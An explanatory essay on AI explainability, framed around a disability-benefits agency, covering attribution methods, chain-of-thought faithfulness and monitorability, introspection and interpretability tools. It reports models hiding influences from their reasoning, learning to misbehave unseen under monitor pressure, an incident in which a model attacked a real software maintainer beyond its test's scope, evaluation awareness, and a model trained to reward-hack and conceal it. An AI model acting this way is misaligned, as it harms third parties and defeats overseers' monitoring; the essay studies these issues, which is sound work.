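Integrated Gradients and three similar methods produced maps whose correlation with the truth averaged about 0.8. One of the three sets a grid point to zero and records the change in output. Plain gradients had a correlation of almost zero, although they had been among the better methods for Bilodeau and colleagues, because the two teams asked different questions. A gradient shows the effect of a small change in temperature, which can be very different from how much the present temperature contributed. Another popular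 method, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, highlighted regions that mattered but mixed up those that raised the prediction with those that lowered it. The same group's *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) extended the approach to convolutional networks.

A correlation of 0.8 is encouraging for scientists who use these methods, but the invented climate resembles system two in that every grid point has its own separate effect. The benchmark therefore leaves out interactions, which are common in real weather and which made the explanation of system one misleading.

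### Language models

*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers adapted LIME and SHAP to language models that classify text, for example to detect fake news or judge the mood of a tweet. The adapted methods kept their old difficulties, in particular the amount of computation they need and the question of how to remove a word. Models that generate text add another difficulty, since each new token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far.

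Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in an existing test of attribution methods. The test randomly blanks out words, keeping those with high attribution scores more often, and measures how far the model's predictions shift. Methods that give many words high scores therefore keep more of the text and look better than they are. On one set of film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and beat Integrated Gradients, which kept about 18. Huang and Chan made every method keep the same share of the text and reran the comparison on Llama and Mistral, two families of open-weight models. Most methods then beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. It is unclear whether the methods rank the most important words badly or the models need a lot of context.

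*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that traces influence through the text the model has already generated as well as through the prompt. The method beat the simpler approach in all 40 tests on two sets of questions, by 11 percent on average. This is an improvement over other attribution methods, but it doesn't establish how accurately any of them describes the model.

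Deleting text is also a weaker test for these models than for a points table. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that a model can often write something plausible from memory after the relevant sentence is deleted. If the disability agency deletes a doctor's note and the draft letter barely changes, the note may have been irrelevant, or the model may have filled the gap with what such letters usually contain. The queue is easier to test than the letter because it has only three possible values.

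### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with inherently interpretable models instead of relying on explanations of black boxes. An explanation that matched everything a black box computes could replace the black box. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong, and the reader cannot tell when.

The first half of the dilemma is true of explanations of a whole model, but not of explanations of single decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues concede something similar to that first half, that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model. But one path through the 5,000-branch decision tree explains one refusal perfectly, and nobody could use that path in place of the tree.

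The second half still holds, and the deceptive models strengthen it. An explanation can closely match a model on the artificial inputs used to build the explanation and still misdescribe every decision the model makes about a real person. Whether the errors matter depends on the use. LIME was good enough to expose the flaw in the newsgroup program, but a claimant who gathers the wrong documents because of a faulty explanation may lose her benefit.

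The conclusion also requires an interpretable model that is accurate enough, and for tables of named facts there often is one. Rudin's example is a rule for predicting rearrest that uses only age, sex and the number of previous offences. It is about as accurate on the Florida data as COMPAS, the commercial score that courts there used. In the pneumonia study, a readable model nearly matched the neural networks. In the invented climate, a linear model explained only 65 percent of the variation because it could fit only straight lines, while the true function was a sum of separate curves. Caruana's readable model has that same form. A set of 458 curves would be tiring to read, though each could be plotted. A readable model may not do as well on every table, so an agency would have to build one and compare.

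Jacovi and Goldberg add that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. For example, some researchers regarded attention weights, which control how much a language model draws on each earlier token, as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on that view.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) weakens the usual reply to Rudin, which is that language and images have no such substitute. The reasoning behind that reply is that a points table cannot be used to assess a personal statement, and no short formula over pixels can identify a tumour. The paper describes an 8-billion-parameter language model trained at the company Guide Labs. The model's score for each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000, plus a separately reported remainder. Its average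 benchmark results were within about 10 percent of those of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. A large neural network still decides which concepts are present in a text, and a concept's label can be incomplete, as when a concept labeled "sports" also carries information about gender. A person therefore cannot fully follow the model's actual computation. The model is also far smaller than the leading systems.

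The disability agency could apply Rudin's advice to part of the job. A language model could extract named facts from the file, such as the length of the illness and the date of the last treatment, and a points table could then be used to assign the claim to a queue. The extraction would remain opaque, but the claimant could check each fact against her own records and recalculate the score. This would work for a rule about 12 months of illness, but much less well for deciding whether her pain is severe enough to prevent regular work, because the model's interpretation of the evidence would settle most of the case before the points table was applied.

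## What a language model says about its own reasons

A language model's explanation of its own reasons is another output of the same model, and it needs checking like any other. When a claim rests mostly on a model's reading of the evidence, asking the model is the obvious way to find out why it read the evidence as it did. This takes one more question, whereas attribution takes many reruns and an analyst.

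### Before and after the answer

A caseworker can ask for an explanation once the model has assigned a claim to a queue. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Let $x$ be the claim file, $c$ the chain of thought, $y$ the queue and $e$ the explanation requested afterwards. The model produces them in this order:

$$c \sim P(c \mid x), \qquad y \sim P(y \mid x, c), \qquad e \sim P(e \mid x, c, y)$$

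In each expression, the model generates the item to the left of the bar from everything to the right of it.

The model writes the explanation after choosing the queue, so the explanation can't have influenced the choice. It could still be accurate, because the same model writes it from the same file. Within one conversation, the model can also draw on activations it computed while choosing the queue, but nothing in the procedure makes it use them. If an engineer inserted a different queue into the conversation and asked the model to explain that one, the explanation would probably be just as fluent.

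The chain of thought is a better candidate, because $y$ depends on $c$. But $y$ also depends directly on $x$, so the file alone may determine the queue, with the reasoning text having no effect. Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting the text short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changed. The answer often changed on some sets of questions but hardly ever on others. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes later work that examined models' activations and found that some had reached an answer early but kept generating reasoning.

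Even if the queue depends entirely on the reasoning text, that text also has a cause. Suppose the model writes "the evidence of disability is weak" because the claimant's statement is in poor English. That sentence lowers her rating, but it doesn't mention the poor English that led the model to write it.

Developers train models for purposes other than describing themselves accurately. Predicting human text teaches a model what explanations usually look like, and ratings of its answers reward explanations that people like. For models that reason at length, developers also reward correct final answers, which favours reasoning text that helps to reach them. A model can do well on all of this and still describe its own computation wrongly. For example, it may give the schoolbook method of addition as its explanation after computing a sum another way.

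### The hint experiment

Researchers can detect when a model's explanation leaves out a cause of its answer by planting that cause themselves. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they showed the models example questions whose correct answer was always option (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning to support it. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers that followed the planted pattern, and only one mentioned the pattern.

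Those models are long out of date, but the design has lasted. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used it on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025):

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say (C).
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)".
3. Keep the question only if the answer switches to (A).
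4. Count how often the reasoning text in the kept cases admits relying on the hint.

The six kinds of hint included the professor's or user's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, a black square beside the correct option in a series of examples, and a snippet of code that appeared to reveal the answer key.

Some answers would have switched by chance even without the hint, so Chen and colleagues corrected for this. In an invented example, 200 answers switch to the hinted option after a hint is added, and 40 switch to the two remaining options combined. Chance apparently accounts for about 20 switches to each option, so the hint probably caused about 180 of the 200. If 45 reasoning texts include a statement that the model used the hint, the corrected rate is 45/180, or 25 percent.

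When a hint changed a model's answer, a reader of the reasoning text would have learned this in an average of 25 percent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model.

The experiment tests for one omission at a time, so a model that admitted every hint could still misdescribe everything else that influenced its answer. Reasoning that omits a hint can still be useful, since it may contain a sound argument for the answer.

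### What newer models admit

Anthropic wrote in its documentation for several 2025 models that hint-based experiments were no longer informative, because the models hardly used the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication by an automated system under human direction at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found otherwise. It covered 30 models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini models from 2026, and all of them still followed some incorrect hints. Newer Claude models did so less than those in the original study. On questions where a black square marked a wrong option, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to that option 24 percent of the time.

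How often models acknowledged a hint they had followed varied by developer, and the open-weight models were the most likely to do so. OpenAI's GPT-5 was fairly open about hints. The GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned them, although they followed incorrect hints more than most models did. For GPT, Gemini and the newest Claude models, only summaries of the reasoning were available for the replication. A summary may leave out a hint that the full text mentions, so these results are not directly comparable with those for older models. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that OpenAI withholds the full text as a safety measure.

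All 30 models were less likely to admit using a hint when it was correct, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact, because a correct hint counts only on questions the model first got wrong, and models sometimes get these right on a second try without help. After the replication removed every question that a model ever answered correctly unaided, the gap was still 19 points. One possible reason is that a model can give a good argument for a correct answer without mentioning the hint. If the same is true of benefits claims, a model would be least likely to disclose an improper influence when the result is easy to defend, which is also when a reviewer is least likely to look for one.

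Each of these percentages depends on who or what reads the reasoning, as well as on the model being tested. The replication used another language model as the judge, and DeepSeek-R1's score was close to the original when the judge was Claude 3 Opus but much higher when it was the newer Claude Opus 4.8. In one case, the reasoning worked through a point of contract law, reached option B, and added that the question's metadata confirmed it. The older judge counted this as admitting reliance on the hint, and the newer one did not. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of open-weight models, got an overall rate of 69.7 percent with one way of classifying the texts and 82.6 percent with another. Comparisons between models are therefore more trustworthy than any single rate, provided the same judge reads all the models' reasoning.

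*Lie to Me* also compared the reasoning text with the answer that users see. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 percent of the answers. Keyword searches are crude, since a text can mention a hint without indicating that it affected the answer, but the difference is still large. The disability agency's letter is an answer of this kind, so if the agency filed only the letters, it would keep the less informative of the two texts.

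### When the model needs the text

A model can use the hints in these experiments without writing anything down, because it only has to copy an option that somebody has pointed out. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that harder tasks are different. A network performs a limited number of steps for each token, so when a problem needs a longer sequence of steps, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back. The chain of thought then works as a memory, and at least some of what determines the answer has to pass through it.

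The original hint study seems to contradict this, because models disclosed using hints less often on graduate-level science questions than on easier ones. But following a hint was just as easy on the harder questions. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used clues that took several steps of reasoning to decode. When models used these clues, the decoding almost always appeared in the text. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a similar result from the MonitorBench benchmark, where misbehaviour was easier to detect when the planted information shaped the intermediate reasoning than when it mainly affected the final response.

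Korbak and colleagues were interested in monitorability, meaning how well someone can detect specific features of a model's behaviour, such as an intention to cheat. This is a lower standard than faithfulness. If a model's reasoning on a claim repeatedly mentions one caseworker's hostile remark, an auditor has a useful lead, even if the reasoning never lists the remark as a factor in the decision.

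*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, measures this by multiplying two rates:

$$\text{score} = \text{share of bad cases flagged} \times \text{share of good cases cleared}$$

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone, but warned that this advantage may be fragile. The paper's score for a monitor multiplies the share of bad cases it flags by the share of good cases it clears. A monitor that flags 90 percent of the bad cases and clears 80 percent of the good ones therefore scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

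Later measurements support the warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*) reported that the model's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-authored the 2025 paper, which asked developers to report such changes.

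In November, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control what their reasoning text contains, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Models got better at solving problems without written reasoning when they learned to predict text better in the first stage of training, and when the design of their networks was changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-written data could increase their control over their reasoning text. Both abilities are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but the team concluded that models will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning as they grow more capable.

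Training can also damage a model's written reasoning directly. If developers penalise a model for reasoning that a monitor flags, the model can learn to misbehave without writing it down. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* attributes this result to a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues. OpenAI therefore tries not to grade chains of thought in training, though it has disclosed doing so by accident for several models. It found no clear harm in those cases but expects that enough such pressure would do harm. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) records a similar policy. A future model might also do its intermediate reasoning in numbers instead of words. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among the ways that monitoring the text could fail, and proposes that developers disclose whether their models still need to write out complex reasoning.

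The argument from necessity only partly helps the disability agency. Adding up treatment periods scattered over 300 pages, to see whether an illness lasted 12 months, may well require the model to write out its steps, and a caseworker can check the dates. But the model could assign a claim to one of three queues from a general impression of the file, with very little written reasoning. The reasoning text is therefore weakest as evidence for the queue decision, which most needs explaining.

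### Can models report their internal states?

A model's self-reports would be more useful if it had information about its own workings that an outsider could not infer from its behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested for this in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical questions, and a second to predict the first one's responses from the same records. The first model predicted itself better, which suggests that it had information the second lacked, but this advantage held only for simple tasks.

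An experiment by Plunkett, Morris and colleagues, in *Self-Interpretability* (2025), is closer to the benefits case. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices, such as which flat or loan to take, according to randomly generated weights. One set of weights might make natural light count for much more than quiet surroundings. The training examples contained only choices, yet the models could afterwards describe the weights with some accuracy. Training the models to give such descriptions made the descriptions more accurate, even for choices the training had not covered. The researchers could check the descriptions against the weights used in training, but an agency does not know the true weights behind its model's ratings.

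In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey, at Anthropic, tested whether models can detect changes to their own activations. He recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, identified the concept in about 20 percent of trials with the most effective settings. It almost never reported an injected thought when he had injected nothing, so the successes were not lucky guesses.

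In another of his tests, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply. When asked about the word, the model usually called it an accident. If he also injected the matching concept into the activations from before the word appeared, the model more often said it had intended the word and gave a reason. The reason was made up, but the answer depended partly on the model's earlier internal state, as an accurate report would. These experiments show that some self-reports are connected to what happens inside a model, but they do not give a caseworker a way to tell which ones.

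### An attack that the model called harmful

A model's statements can also differ from its actions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

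In its reasoning, the model had called the maintainer a "persona", as if he or she were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The AISI team took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

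With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When it continued the task instead of answering, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in three of 25 samples. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked when they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people.

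The reasoning text was available throughout, but it was often misleading. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was no evidence either way. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They warn that an automated monitor may accept such arguments and fail to flag the behaviour. In many attacks, the model did not consider real-world harm in its reasoning.

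The size of the gap depends on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. The experiments also cover only hacking exercises, and the team had to rely on the models' own text for much of its analysis. Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to audit a system by interviewing it. If an inspector asks the agency's model whether poor English should lower a claimant's rating, it will almost certainly say no, but the inspector would still have to test how it rates claims.

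### A true reason that made no difference

The agency could run its own version of the hint experiment. Suppose a claimant has severe back pain, and two doctors disagree about whether she can work. Her file also contains a previous caseworker's remark, "Sounded fine on the phone." The model puts her claim in the "likely to fail" queue and drafts a letter that cites the report of the doctor who thinks she can work.

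An engineer reruns the model several times on altered copies of the file:

| Second doctor's report | Caseworker's remark | Queue |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Likely to fail |
| Present | Removed | More evidence needed |
| Removed | Present | Likely to fail |

The remark determined the queue, and the report had no effect on it. But the report is genuine, the letter describes it accurately, and an official may lawfully prefer it to the first doctor's. The letter therefore correctly justifies a refusal, but misstates what determined the model's output.

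A caseworker who compares the letter with the file will find nothing wrong with the letter. The remark might have appeared in the model's reasoning text, so the agency has good reason to keep that text if its supplier provides it. If the remark didn't appear there, only the reruns would have revealed its influence.

A caseworker who has read both medical reports and agrees with the second doctor can still sign the letter, because the decision is then her own. But she cannot truthfully tell the claimant that the system gave its rating because of that doctor's report.

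## What can be read from the inside of a large model

Rerunning the agency's model on altered files can show that a caseworker's remark changed which queue a claimant was put in, but only if somebody thinks to remove the remark. Researchers who study a model's activations hope to find influences that nobody has thought to test. With access to the model's internals, they can record every number the network computes while processing a file, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

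### Probes

A probe is a small scoring rule fitted to a model's activations. Let $h$ be the activations at one layer, usually several thousand numbers, when the model reaches the end of a claimant's statement. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, $w\cdot h+b$, and converts it to a probability $p$ as in the rental example. To build a probe for poor English, the disability agency would label a few thousand statements as fluent or not, run the model on them, and choose $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high for those that are not. If the probe then sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information about the claimant's English.

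A system that reads text can hardly avoid registering how well somebody wrote it, but the model may still ignore that information when it picks a queue. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. If most of the labelled statements in poor English came from one regional office, the probe might respond to the layout of that office's form rather than to the English.

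An internal signal can warn of a behavior without establishing its cause. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a signal that accompanies reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating) and probes that detect it while the model is running. Probes take little compute because they add one weighted sum to a computation the model already performs. But someone has to decide in advance what to look for and collect examples of it, so a probe for poor English won't reveal the effect of a caseworker's remark.

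### Splitting activations into features

Reading a network's units one by one does not work well, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units and so cannot give each concept its own unit.

As a toy example, suppose a layer passes on only two numbers but has to represent three topics: back pain, depression and missing records. It can use (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are arrows 120 degrees apart. Later layers can distinguish the topics as long as only one comes up at a time. But neither number stands for a single topic, since the first is −0.5 for both depression and missing records.

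A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$f=\max(0,\;W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise, on average over a large body of text,

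$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The left-hand term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The right-hand term, an L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every nonzero entry in $f$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. In the toy case, a successful autoencoder would have three entries, one for each topic, and a file with missing records would activate only the last. Researchers call these entries features. They name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or by having a language model read them.

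The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If one feature at a strength of 1 would rebuild an activation perfectly, training favours the strength $f$ that minimises $(1-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is $f=1-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.2$, the autoencoder gives a strength of 0.9. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, presents a version that reduces this bias.

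A more serious worry is that the features might not be the ones the network uses. Because nobody knows the true features of a real model, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data generated from chosen features. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although they accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

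Tests on practical tasks have been disappointing too. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that differed from the training examples. Plain probes did better, and the team made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that autoencoders at first looked promising for jobs such as spotting poor-quality datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results. They added in a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that lower reconstruction error may not be a good guide to usefulness.

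These comparisons are slightly unfair to autoencoders. A probe starts with labelled examples of what it has to find, whereas autoencoders are appealing because they might find something nobody had labelled. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders may be useful for other tasks.

### Changing a feature

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature partway through the computation and letting the rest run as usual. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model produced "Austin". It could have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

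The researchers found a group of features active for Texas. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a matching question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The model must therefore have relied at least partly on an intermediate step. It also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised association may have contributed.

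Suppressing a feature and checking whether the model's output changes gives much better evidence of cause than a successful probe. The disability agency could suppress a feature for poor English and see whether a claim moves to a different queue. This avoids one risk of rewriting the claimant's statement, which might accidentally change the facts as well. But the feature may also represent something besides poor English, in which case suppressing it would, like a rewrite, change more than the English.

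Another problem is that changing a model's output can require activating features far above their normal level. Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal level to make the model produce synonyms instead of antonyms. Such an experiment shows what a feature can make a model do, which may not be what the feature does in ordinary use. LIME and SHAP raise a similar difficulty when they run a model on inputs it would never receive. A feature can also influence the output even when an intervention on it has no effect, because the model may reach the same output by another route. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes to the answer in almost every prompt they investigated.

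### Tracing an answer back through the network

Attribution graphs combine features and interventions to trace a whole computation. (They are unrelated to the method of the same name that traces influence through a model's written reasoning.) Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the procedure:

1. Train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the layers that contain the network's ordinary units. The training objective is again an error term plus a penalty for active features.
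2. Substitute its features for those units, which gives a "replacement model" that is easier to read.
3. For one prompt, add correction terms so that the replacement gives exactly the original's output.
4. Compute how much each active feature contributed to every later feature and to the output.
5. Remove the features and connections that matter least, and group the remaining features by meaning.
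6. Test the resulting story by changing features in the original model.

The contribution in step 4 is a product,

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active feature $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to feature $t$. The contributions arriving at $t$ add up exactly to its input, much as the lines of a points table add up to a score.

Part of that exactness is artificial. The best replacement for a small test model predicted the same next token as the original in only about 50 percent of cases, on prompts that left out the easiest predictions. The corrections remove the remaining differences for one prompt, but they are numbers that nobody can interpret. They guarantee only that the outputs match. The replacement might still produce those outputs by a different mechanism, which is why step 6 matters.

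The method also treats the attention weights, which link each token to earlier ones, as fixed. A graph can therefore show that information moved from one part of a text to another, but not why. This is a large omission for a benefits claim, because if a model picked one hostile remark out of 300 pages, an auditor would most want to know why.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used a graph to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that the model uses two main routes in parallel.

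One route estimates the rough size of the answer. Features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other route handles the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into a "lookup table" feature, which responds to that combination of endings and promotes answers ending in 5. The two routes then combine, and the model answers 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

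The researchers then asked the model how it had reached this answer, in a conversation where it had just given it. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They also computed a graph for the answer in that conversation, and found the same features as before and no step that corresponds to carrying the one.

The model's explanation therefore disagrees with the interpretation of its inner workings. There is good reason to prefer the interpretation, because the researchers had mapped how these features respond to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They also found the same lookup feature at work in text that contains no written sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. There the model has to predict the year of publication. The year before the journal was founded was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. When the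 researchers replaced the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 with the one for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

The explanation is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9, apparently from memory, as a person would. It is also a valid justification of the answer, because anyone who follows the steps will get 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method.

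Addition is convenient to study because the right answer is fixed and thousands of similar questions are easy to generate. The researchers also traced what happened inside the model as it wrote out its working on a harder problem. It started from the user's suggested answer and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate result that would lead there. This is closer to a refusal letter whose reasons were made up to fit a decision already made.

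### How often the graphs work

The paper's successes are selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The graphs also take time to read. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of a graph's nodes and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20 percent, but what remains can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. When the method works, an experienced researcher can usually understand the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. At that rate, 1,000 refused claims would take at least 1,000 hours, and if the success rate carried over, only about 250 of them would yield a satisfying account. The success rate might well be lower, since a medical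 file is far longer and messier than a sentence about Dallas.

The worst limit for an auditor is that finding no problem proves little. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss the computation that matters for safety. They would count finding no problem as only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

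More than one circuit can also pass the same tests. Maxime Méloux and colleagues demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained the networks on simple logical functions, such as deciding whether exactly one of two statements is true. A person could compute that as "at least one is true, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the right answer for all four possible inputs.

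Méloux and colleagues found many circuits in a single trained network that each reproduced its behaviour, and many incompatible interpretations of the same circuit. Different algorithms also passed tests based on interventions. Nobody can run such a search on a large model, so it is unclear how common the problem is there. More data rule out some competing explanations, but a larger network also allows more of them.

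Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe addition differently in three other, mid-sized models. They concluded that these models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add by turning around it as if around a clock face. This does not contradict the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, because the models are different. The accounts may overlap, since a clock face with ten positions can keep track of a last digit. But it would be risky for an agency to assume that an interpretation of one supplier's model applies to another's.

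How much this matters depends on the use. An engineer can work with either of two circuits if both predict the same effect whenever someone changes a file. But two incompatible accounts that fit equally well are a serious problem for an agency that wants to state as fact how its model reached a rating.

### Turning activations into text

The newest tools put a model's activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one of the simplest, the Jacobian lens, which lists single words for the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a text to get one fixed conversion for each layer. An improved version discards the positions that mostly add noise. Another tool, *LatentQA*, trains a language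 model to answer open questions about activations, such as whether the text they came from was in English.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the need for a question. They make two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser $V$, receives the activations from a single token and writes a short description $z$. The other, the reconstructor $R$, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. The researchers train both to minimise the average of

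$$\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2,\qquad z\sim V(z\mid h)$$

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a paragraph of English, where a sparse autoencoder would give a list of features. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that researchers cannot check a description directly, because nobody knows what an activation really encodes. They instead reward the description for containing enough information to rebuild the activation. As with a sparse autoencoder, the error is the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one.

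The formula does not require the description to be true, or even readable. The researchers keep it readable by first training the verbaliser on summaries of text and then discouraging it from drifting too far. The finished tools accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations, leaving 20 to 40 percent unexplained.

The tool has already led researchers to a cause they had not suspected. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. One of these messages mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began its reply, as if the user were a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they found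 such examples when they searched the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested. In 10 of 16 sets of test questions, the descriptions pointed to such awareness in more than 5 percent of conversations. In seven of those 10, the model's own text never mentioned it. Nobody can observe the model's true belief, so the researchers rewrote test questions to seem more realistic and checked whether the descriptions then pointed to awareness less often. They generally did, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

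In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide this. Agents with the new tool could identify the root cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, even though finding something unexpected should be their main strength. The new tool's results depended on which layer it read, and the output of a version that read a later layer did not mention the reward system at all.

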